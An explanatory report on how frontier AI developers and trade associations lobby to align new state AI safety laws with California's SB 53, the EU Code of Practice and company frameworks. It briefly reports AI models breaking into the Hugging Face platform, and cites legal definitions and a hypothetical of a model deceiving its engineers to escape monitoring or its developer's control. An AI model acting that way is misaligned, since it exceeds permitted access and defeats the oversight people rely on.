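# How Frontier AI Developers Lobby for New Laws to Match Existing Safety Rules

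## The existing rules and the ways a new law can be made to match them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. Before 2025, the companies themselves wrote most of the rules aimed at these models' gravest risks. Then the European Union published a code of practice for such models. California enacted SB 53, the first US state law on frontier AI safety, and New York and Illinois followed.

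Frontier developers have repeatedly asked lawmakers to match a new law to an existing law, a code or a company's own policy (a harmonization request). They argue that matching rules spare them duplicate work. Critics reply that a company with a say in which rule everyone copies will pick one it already meets, and that the rule then becomes hard to improve. Much of this dispute depends on what a few documents contain.

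### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document that explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Typically, the company picks a danger, such as a model that could run a serious cyberattack on its own, and sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes real. It tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and decide whether to go on. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger controls in place. In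 a purely voluntary framework, the company makes all of these choices, including where to set the threshold.

Twenty companies agreed to the basic idea of a written safety framework in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core in all of them: a written framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes the overlap largely to the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups working on the American bills and the European code at about the same time. Lawmakers therefore adopted a kind of document that companies already produced, and how much they added to it is one of the main points in dispute.

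### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and imposed duties on computing providers. Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, and SB 53 incorporated its recommendations. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

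The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It covers two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties are these:

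- Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to cover ten subjects, among them risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
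- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- Large developers must also send that office regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
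- No frontier developer may retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel.
- The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework.

The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Most incidents that a company must report involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls,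 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safeguards but holds it accountable for describing them truthfully and doing what it promised. The law does not bar a company from releasing a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, in which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies check the claims.

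The text that other states now copy was already a compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the nearly final bill, lists what the sponsors gave up to meet opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for further amendments.

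### What signatories to the EU Code accept

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail, and companies may sign it or not. Its safety chapter concerns models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's line, though its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it, as they explain in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text. Companies that sign this chapter commit to:

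- adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy;
- assess every covered model for four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation) and look for others;
- fix measurable risk tiers in advance, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under them;
- report to the AI Office on each model before release, and use outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as an existing one or no suitable experts are available;
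- report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The third commitment makes the decision to proceed depend on a test fixed in advance, which SB 53 does not require. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company still chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET also criticises how little the public sees, since signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. Roughly speaking, companies disclose more to the public under California's law and more to the regulator under the European code.

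Regulators presume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. According to the *General FAQ* (European Commission, 2025), a company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way, for instance with a point-by-point comparison against the Code, and may face more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw at any time. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign.

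One document can meet much of what both sets of rules require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework and marked which passages are based on the Code and which on SB 53 (METR, 2025).

### Four kinds of harmonization request

In the simplest kind of request, a developer asks legislators to write company practice into law. Anthropic did this when, as CSIS notes, it offered legislators its Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a template for state, federal or international rules. Such a law binds companies that never adopted the practice and stops those that did from quietly dropping it.

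Deemed compliance, by contrast, keeps the new law's duties but gives some companies another way to satisfy them. In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat developers as compliant once they sign the EU Code or enter a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models. SB 53 as enacted has a deemed-compliance clause, but it applies only to incident reporting, and only if the state designates a federal standard at least substantially equivalent to California's. OpenAI's proposal required only that a developer join the other regime, whereas a company that uses SB 53's clause and then fails to meet the federal standard has broken California law.

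A state can also copy another state's text and add to it. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, in a statement cited in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York did this with the RAISE Act, its own frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul brought the final version close to SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) explains. Illinois's SB 315 has much the same structure and adds mandatory independent audits, a national first according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

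The last kind is federal adoption with preemption, in which Congress adopts the shared rules and overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI's version is "reverse federalism". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) urges states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later codify, and adds that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place." Congress could codify the rules without preempting the states, but recent drafts do both. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

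### Floors and ceilings

SB 53 sets a floor, or minimum, for California statutes. Its duties add to those in other laws, so a later statute can require more. For the state's cities and counties, it sets a ceiling, or maximum, because it voids any local rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Identical wording can have opposite effects. A federal law that copied SB 53's duties word for word would set a national minimum if it let states go further. If it barred them from doing so, Illinois could lose its audits. A deemed-compliance clause can limit a state law more narrowly, because once a company qualifies through the other regime, the state cannot hold it to any stricter duty the clause covers.

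### Four signs of entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule hard to replace with a stricter or different one, to the benefit of companies that already meet it. Accusations of entrenchment tend to be about motive, which outsiders can rarely establish, but four signs are easier to check.

A company may already meet the rule it asks for, which can be tested by comparing the rule with what the company did before. The legislature partly answered this for SB 53's central duty when it found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. By contrast, CSET judged the measures in the Code's safety chapter significantly more rigorous than the best practice of 2025.

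A request to match a new law to existing rules can also displace a stricter rule, and the evidence for this is in the bill's earlier draft. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version matched to SB 53 has no such ban.

The resulting rules also differ in how hard they are to change. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years. A preemptive federal law would shut the states out while the preemption lasted, which is three years in the House draft. Rules can also become hard to change without anyone intending it. Ziosi warns that governments that respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies.

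The fourth sign is that rivals bear more of the cost. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring during development and stronger cybersecurity to SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could build a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary. His concern applies only if the new requirements reach smaller companies, and SB 53 currently applies most of its requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

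A request can show only some of these signs. The August 2026 request arguably shows the first, since OpenAI said it had already tightened its own safeguards at great cost, and possibly the fourth. It clearly lacks the second, because it would have made the law stricter. OpenAI's letter from a year earlier looks almost like the reverse. In it, OpenAI proposed letting a signature or a voluntary testing agreement substitute for California's own duties, but also urged the state to exempt smaller developers.

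### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the first version of the RAISE Act. |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate strikes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice. |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect. |
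| 11 August 2025 | OpenAI asks California for deemed compliance. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| December 2025 | A White House order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| March 2026 | New York rewrites the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely. |
| March 2026 | The White House recommends a light federal AI law that preempts state laws. |
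| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's House draft proposes three years of preemption. |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with annual independent audits. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's general-purpose model duties begins. |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53. |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI sets out reverse federalism and backs four more California bills. |
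| 14 September 2026 | News reports describe the Senate draft that would override state AI laws. |
| 10 November 2026 | The Carnegie Endowment publishes *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. |
| Due by 1 January 2027 | California's Department of Technology owes the legislature its first advice on whom SB 53 should cover. |

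## The case for one matching set of rules: OpenAI and the trade associations

OpenAI and the large technology trade associations both complain that a different safety law in each state would make a developer repeat the same work for a model it sells everywhere. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with other regimes, and in 2026 it asked states to copy one another. But the associations have mostly argued that states should not pass these laws at all.

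### Duplicate work, missing expertise and a stuck Congress

A company might find that one of its models deceived its engineers to escape monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York's legislature first wanted companies to report such incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill. The EU Code sets its own deadlines. The company's lawyers have to check the same incident against several definitions and deadlines, with help from the engineers who are trying to fix the fault. Each additional state adds compliance costs, but reports beyond the first one or two hardly make the public any safer.

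States also lack some of the expertise needed to test models. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information that federal agencies hold and states generally lack. In OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane wrote that national bodies can carry out reviews and testing "that a state simply cannot do."

Two attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation failed in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. Congress also did not pass a safety standard of its own. If a few large states enact the same law, developers will probably follow it nationwide, and Congress will have a tested text that it can adopt later.

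Some advocates of uniformity go further than OpenAI. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025 that worry about states interfering in national affairs had helped bring about the Constitution. In his view, states cannot treat Congress's silence on a national issue as permission to act. His argument counts against matching state laws, which OpenAI now supports, as well as conflicting ones.

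In the post that accompanied the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slows innovation without improving safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most state rules concern particular uses of AI and that only a few states were debating rules for developers, and it concluded that the feared chaos "has not materialized." It named Colorado as the one state with a sweeping law that reaches developers, and Colorado's leaders were already considering changes to the law. Phillips-Robins and Singer likewise found in February 2026 that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. They attribute this to New York copying California, so their finding weakens the warning about a patchwork but supports OpenAI's proposal for matching rules.

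The point about expertise is sound, but it applies to fewer laws than OpenAI implied. Under SB 53, California collects documents from companies and holds the companies to them, which doesn't require a security clearance. OpenAI could make a better case by pointing out that neither California's law nor New York's specifies how officials should analyse the incident reports and internal-use assessments that companies send them, a gap Phillips-Robins and Singer identify.

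### The letter of 11 August 2025

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047 and to leave AI rules to the federal government so that laws would not vary by state. The 2025 letter was more accommodating, at least in form. Lehane recommended that California "take the lead in harmonizing" its rules with emerging global standards. He did not name SB 53, but the bill was then before the Assembly and still contained its audit requirement.

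The key request was for deemed compliance. Lehane asked California to consider developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had also committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models, so it was about to qualify by both routes.

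Besides the exemption for smaller developers, Lehane asked the state to avoid liability rules that might drive them out of California. He warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI blamed in its post for making housing much harder to build. He also argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and gain from the burden on their American rivals. In return, he said OpenAI might be the first to sign a "California Approach" built on the existing frameworks.

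The comparison with CEQA is weak. That law subjects individual projects to environmental review and lets opponents sue. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval for a model, and only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. Lehane also did not estimate how much duplicate state rules would add to costs.

### A developer signs the Code and then breaks it

In a hypothetical case, a large developer signs the safety chapter of the Code. Six months later it releases a model without the risk assessment its own framework requires. It then waits two months to tell any government that the model had deceived its engineers in the dangerous way described above.

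Under SB 53 as enacted, California's Attorney General could sue over both the broken framework and the late report. Under OpenAI's clause, read literally, the state would have no case, because the developer has signed and signing makes it compliant.

| SB 53 duty | SB 53 as enacted | OpenAI's clause, after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney General can sue | California cannot enforce it |
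| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Attorney General can sue | California cannot enforce it |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Attorney General can sue | California cannot enforce it; the EU's AI Office can act on failures to report under EU rules |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General can sue | California cannot enforce it |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney General can sue | California cannot enforce it, though general fraud law still applies |
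| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Employees can sue | Unclear; the state's general whistleblower law still applies |

The last row is unclear because Lehane did not define "state requirements", and SB 53's whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, separate from the safety duties. The general whistleblower law is only a partial substitute because it mainly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. Newsom's expert group on frontier AI had pointed out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law.

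Europe could still act against the developer under the AI Act itself, but California would depend entirely on a foreign regulator's willingness to do so. If the developer sold the model only in the United States, that regulator might be unable to act, because the Act applies to the European market. Lehane also did not explain what would happen if a company signed the Code and later withdrew, as the Code allows.

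More charitably, Lehane may have assumed that signatories would keep their word, since elsewhere in the letter he wrote of companies that "adhere" to global and federal systems. Even then, Californians would have lost information, because the Code requires companies to tell the public less than SB 53 does. A narrower clause, covering only the duties that two regimes share and only for as long as the company met them, could have resolved most of the complaint about duplicate work.

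### Critics of the clause and OpenAI's response

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by the pseudonymous newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds (2025), draws a useful distinction between harmonization and substitution. Governments harmonize when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but each keeps the power to enforce its own law. The essay argues that OpenAI was asking for substitution, in which one regime cancels the other. Several passages that the essay presents as quotations do not appear in the letter, but the distinction fits the letter's wording.

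The same writer objected that the Code is voluntary, and that California would have fewer means of enforcement than the EU kept for itself. The second objection is stronger, because the Code is backed by a binding Act. The federal route looks even weaker because, as the writer noted, CAISI agreements are voluntary and cover particular tests, the results need not be public, and California cannot enforce them. On expertise, nomadsvagabonds conceded that a state should not run tests involving classified biological threats, but argued that it can still require public safety plans and incident reports.

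OpenAI seems to have said little in direct response. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quoted a reply to Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI and had criticised the company. The speaker was uneasy about "the vibes of what we've been putting out." OpenAI's later proposals were a more substantial answer. The essay had complained that the company wanted federal rules without proposing any, and in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines line by line. When Lehane set out what states should require in July 2026, he no longer suggested that they accept a signature instead.

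### What California and New York did with the idea

California adopted only the part of the idea that avoids duplicate incident reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, provided its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant to the extent that it does so. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard weakens.

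In the example above, the late report would therefore still be a matter for California, as would the broken framework, which the clause does not cover. Signing the EU Code would not qualify, because the Code is not federal. A private testing agreement with CAISI would probably not qualify either, since it is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document.

California's clause also covers federal guidance documents, which are usually optional. A developer that chooses to follow a designated document can therefore face a state penalty for departing from it. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, would have let a voluntary commitment displace a binding duty.

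SB 53 also accommodates existing practice in smaller ways. A company can include its transparency report in the system card it already publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, limits and tests. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with federal ones as far as the law's purposes allow.

New York borrowed the federal-equivalence clause. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the RAISE Act lets the state designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own transparency standard, and companies can then comply by meeting the federal rule. If "transparency standard" covers more than incident reports, New York's clause is broader than the original.

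These clauses depend on a federal standard. In December 2025 the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to do that. They add that it or another agency could publish non-binding guidance, which states could choose to accept.

### Reverse federalism

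By 2026 OpenAI had a broader plan, which was to encourage states to pass the same rules instead of asking each state to recognise someone else's. In a May interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane said the aim was for big states to "come together and mirror each other" until they had created a national standard in practice. He took it for granted that Democratic states such as California would regulate, and said the open question "was what kind".

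Lehane considered governors "incredibly important" because bills end up on their desks and because, in his view, Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul worried that an overly strict law would cost their states some of the gains from AI. Newsom's spokesperson denied that one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates view much less favourably than he does.

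In July, after the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed three elements that states should share:

- a written safety framework, with risk assessments that the developer makes public along with their results;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent, objective audits.

He accepted that legislators often add other provisions to win votes. But he warned that without discipline the country risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that regulators would struggle to enforce and that would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies. He also warned of "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews that belong with federal experts. He was happy for states to keep experimenting outside frontier safety, for instance with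 protections for young people and with electricity policy.

If states are going to converge on one kind of law, a disclosure law is a reasonable choice because it is less likely than a technical standard to be out of date within a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws, describes mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

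The boundary between a core element and creep is harder to defend. Lehane wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on all three elements, yet only Illinois requires audits. He described that requirement as a complement to the other two laws, and OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill. Illinois thus added a substantial duty, which Lehane counted as a core element. His essay offers no test that a legislator in a fourth state could use to judge whether the next addition is an improvement or creep.

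In August 2026, five weeks after the essay, OpenAI asked for additions of its own, in the form of monitoring and cybersecurity duties. The request followed a break-in by its models at the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the incident had not triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. Neither duty fits neatly under the three elements, and Lehane had placed security standards on his list for a federal law. In September the company also backed AB 1864, a California bill on AI-driven biological threats, and Forkast reported that Lehane again called this reverse federalism. OpenAI evidently does not treat the three elements as a limit on what it will support, which is to its credit, but "policy creep" then means little more than additions OpenAI dislikes.

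Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, thought the name was inflated. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web. He still welcomed the August request. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that wants federal law to override the states. Both efforts could lead to a single national rule, but for now OpenAI is asking states to legislate while the super PAC tries to take away their power to do so.

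To set a national standard, the plan also has to work in Republican states. Politico questioned how much influence Lehane, a former Democratic strategist, would have there. Somewhat encouragingly, Phillips-Robins and Singer note that legislators in Utah and Michigan had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53.

### Trade associations against a patchwork

The associations used much of the same language to oppose the laws that OpenAI now wants states to copy. The day after Lehane wrote to Newsom, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked the governor to veto SB 53 if it reached him in its current form. It wrote that regulation this broad "should be a federal issue" and that "a state patchwork of model-level regulation does not benefit consumers." It had made a similar argument a year earlier in its *CTA Statement on Governor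 Newsom Veto of AI Bill SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, but that had not removed the objection. The association also complained specifically about independent audits, which the legislature dropped a few weeks later.

NetChoice, another industry association, listed the patchwork first among its reasons for opposing the RAISE Act. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, told Hochul that the bill would "contribute to a harmful patchwork of state-level regulations." When he wrote in June 2025, no state had enacted a frontier safety law that the bill could conflict with. His other reasons had little to do with harmonization. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* adds that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of AI and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment.

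The Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance joined NetChoice and several others in signing a letter against the RAISE Act, published by the R Street Institute (2025). They wanted the state to encourage industry best practice, support research, and enforce existing laws against misuse instead of passing a new law. That approach would have left frontier developers with no new duties. In a separate letter quoted in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale."

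TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in part, the groups asked for the bill to align more closely with the report of Newsom's expert group. They objected to "a special, one-off standard for a single sector" on whistleblowers because California already had a general law, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties.

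The trade associations also objected to SB 53's focus on large developers, arguing that small ones can build dangerous models too. The expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, which gave their view credible support. OpenAI, however, had asked the state to exempt smaller developers. Both OpenAI and the associations called for harmonized rules in Sacramento that summer, but they did not mean the same thing by "harmonize".

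The RAISE Act came close to testing the patchwork argument. If conflicting laws were the problem, bringing New York's law close to California's should have largely solved it. But the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, issued after Hochul signed the amended version, still said the law "adds to a growing patchwork" for small developers. The network, which represents startups, had already protested against SB 53. Its director, Day (2025), warned of "50 different compliance regimes" in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*. The complaint has some merit, since even matching laws bring separate filings and regulators, but few startups are large enough to be subject to either state's main duties. Because the network objected even to a near-copy of California's law, it is unlikely to accept any state law.

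By September 2026 OpenAI and the associations openly disagreed. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, but the Business Software Alliance opposed them, arguing that they could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors could indeed face different rules in Illinois and California, but OpenAI seems to have judged that risk worth taking.

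### Where Google, Microsoft and Meta stood

The positions of these three companies are harder to determine, because much of their opposition came through associations. They lobbied more directly in 2024. KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against a California bill on discriminatory AI that year, when SB 1047 also faced heavy industry lobbying. In 2025, none of the four appeared on the Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53.

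Gizmodo reported that Google and Meta both belonged to groups that opposed SB 53, and named the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress. In New York, Tech:NYC, which represents both companies, strongly urged Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An association's position is only indirect evidence of what any one member wants, but members as large as Google and Meta could presumably have objected to these positions in public, and neither seems to have done so.

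KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta's own statement, made after Newsom had signed SB 53, in which a spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code two months earlier, so OpenAI's proposal would have helped it only if it had made an agreement with a federal agency. Google and Microsoft had signed the Code and could have used the clause straight away.

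Microsoft's position is the least documented. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic named Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that already took a similar approach to publishing safety frameworks and model documentation. This suggests that the law would have required little change from Microsoft, but it does not establish whether the company wanted it.

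## Anthropic's case for writing current practice into law and then raising it

Anthropic asked California to require what the leading developers said they were already doing, a simpler request than deemed compliance. That position is easy to attack because a company gives up little by supporting a rule it already meets. Anthropic's answer is that a legal duty is harder to escape than a voluntary practice, which companies can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient. That answer can now be tested against Anthropic's own safety framework, which the company rewrote less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

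### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. LegiScan's log of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the Assembly passed it only four days later, on 12 September, by 59 votes to 7, and that the Senate approved the final text the next day by 29 to 8.

Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It cited the system cards it releases with new models and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it has published since 2023. The law would make such practices an obligation, so a company that stopped publishing a framework, or ignored the one it had published, would risk a penalty as well as bad press.

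Anthropic wanted a legal requirement because of competition between developers. Safety testing takes time and staff, and publishing the results can embarrass the company. If one developer cuts back and releases its models sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same. Anthropic warned that without a law, labs could face "growing incentives to dial back" both safety and disclosure. A law that binds every large developer removes the advantage of cutting back, but only on the practices it covers. SB 53 mostly covers disclosure and lets developers choose their own safeguards.

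Anthropic saw this as a strength, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It had been lukewarm about that bill too. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic had objected to the state taking enforcement action before any harm occurred. Even after amendments narrowed that power, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that ambiguous wording about auditors might restore some of it. The general argument is that the science of testing models changes too quickly for a statute to prescribe the right test. That's reasonable, but without a prescribed test, a developer with weak safeguards can comply by describing them honestly.

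Anthropic also said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, as did OpenAI and the trade associations. Unlike the associations, Anthropic concluded that California should act anyway, because AI would keep advancing before the federal government acted.

Anthropic asked for three improvements in the same statement. It thought the threshold of 10^26 computing operations was acceptable to begin with but might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations, and regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed.

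More detailed reporting would probably have cost Anthropic less than it cost its rivals, since Anthropic said it already documented this work. Anthropic's request for updatable rules is evidence against a charge of entrenchment, although a regulator with the power to update the rules could also loosen them. California did not grant the request. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the independent audits they had just dropped. Transformer wrote that this cut left enforcement more dependent on "trust" than "verify".

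### Earlier versions of the proposal

Anthropic had been making this case since at least March 2025, when Newsom's expert working group released its draft report. In its response, Anthropic said that many of the group's recommendations matched practices it already followed, and that transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology. It pointed out that no law required a frontier company to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and that some companies therefore did not publish one. SB 53 later required a policy but let companies choose most of the commitments in it.

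On 7 July 2025, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, a template for legislation under which large developers would publish a "Secure Development Framework". Anthropic calls this "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy and other leading developers' frameworks. It argued that a law would standardize good practice without fixing its details, and would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

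| Subject | Anthropic's existing practice | Its July 2025 template | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish one and certify compliance with it | Publish one and follow it |
| Information about each model | System cards | Publish a system card at release | Publish a transparency report at release |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy | Make it illegal to lie about compliance, so that existing protections apply | New protections, and an anonymous channel at large developers |
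| Safety incidents | No example in the endorsement | No duty to report | Report to the state, usually within 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | No example in the endorsement | No separate duty | Send the state regular confidential summaries |
| Size of company | Not applicable | Possible cut-offs of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | More than $500 million in revenue for most duties |

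The match is closest for frameworks and system cards, which are also the most visible parts of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed duties on incidents and internal use that it had left out of its own template. The resemblance doesn't establish who borrowed from whom, because legislators and Anthropic were both drawing on the working group's report and on documents that several developers had already published.

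### Lobbying on the bill, and a later appointment

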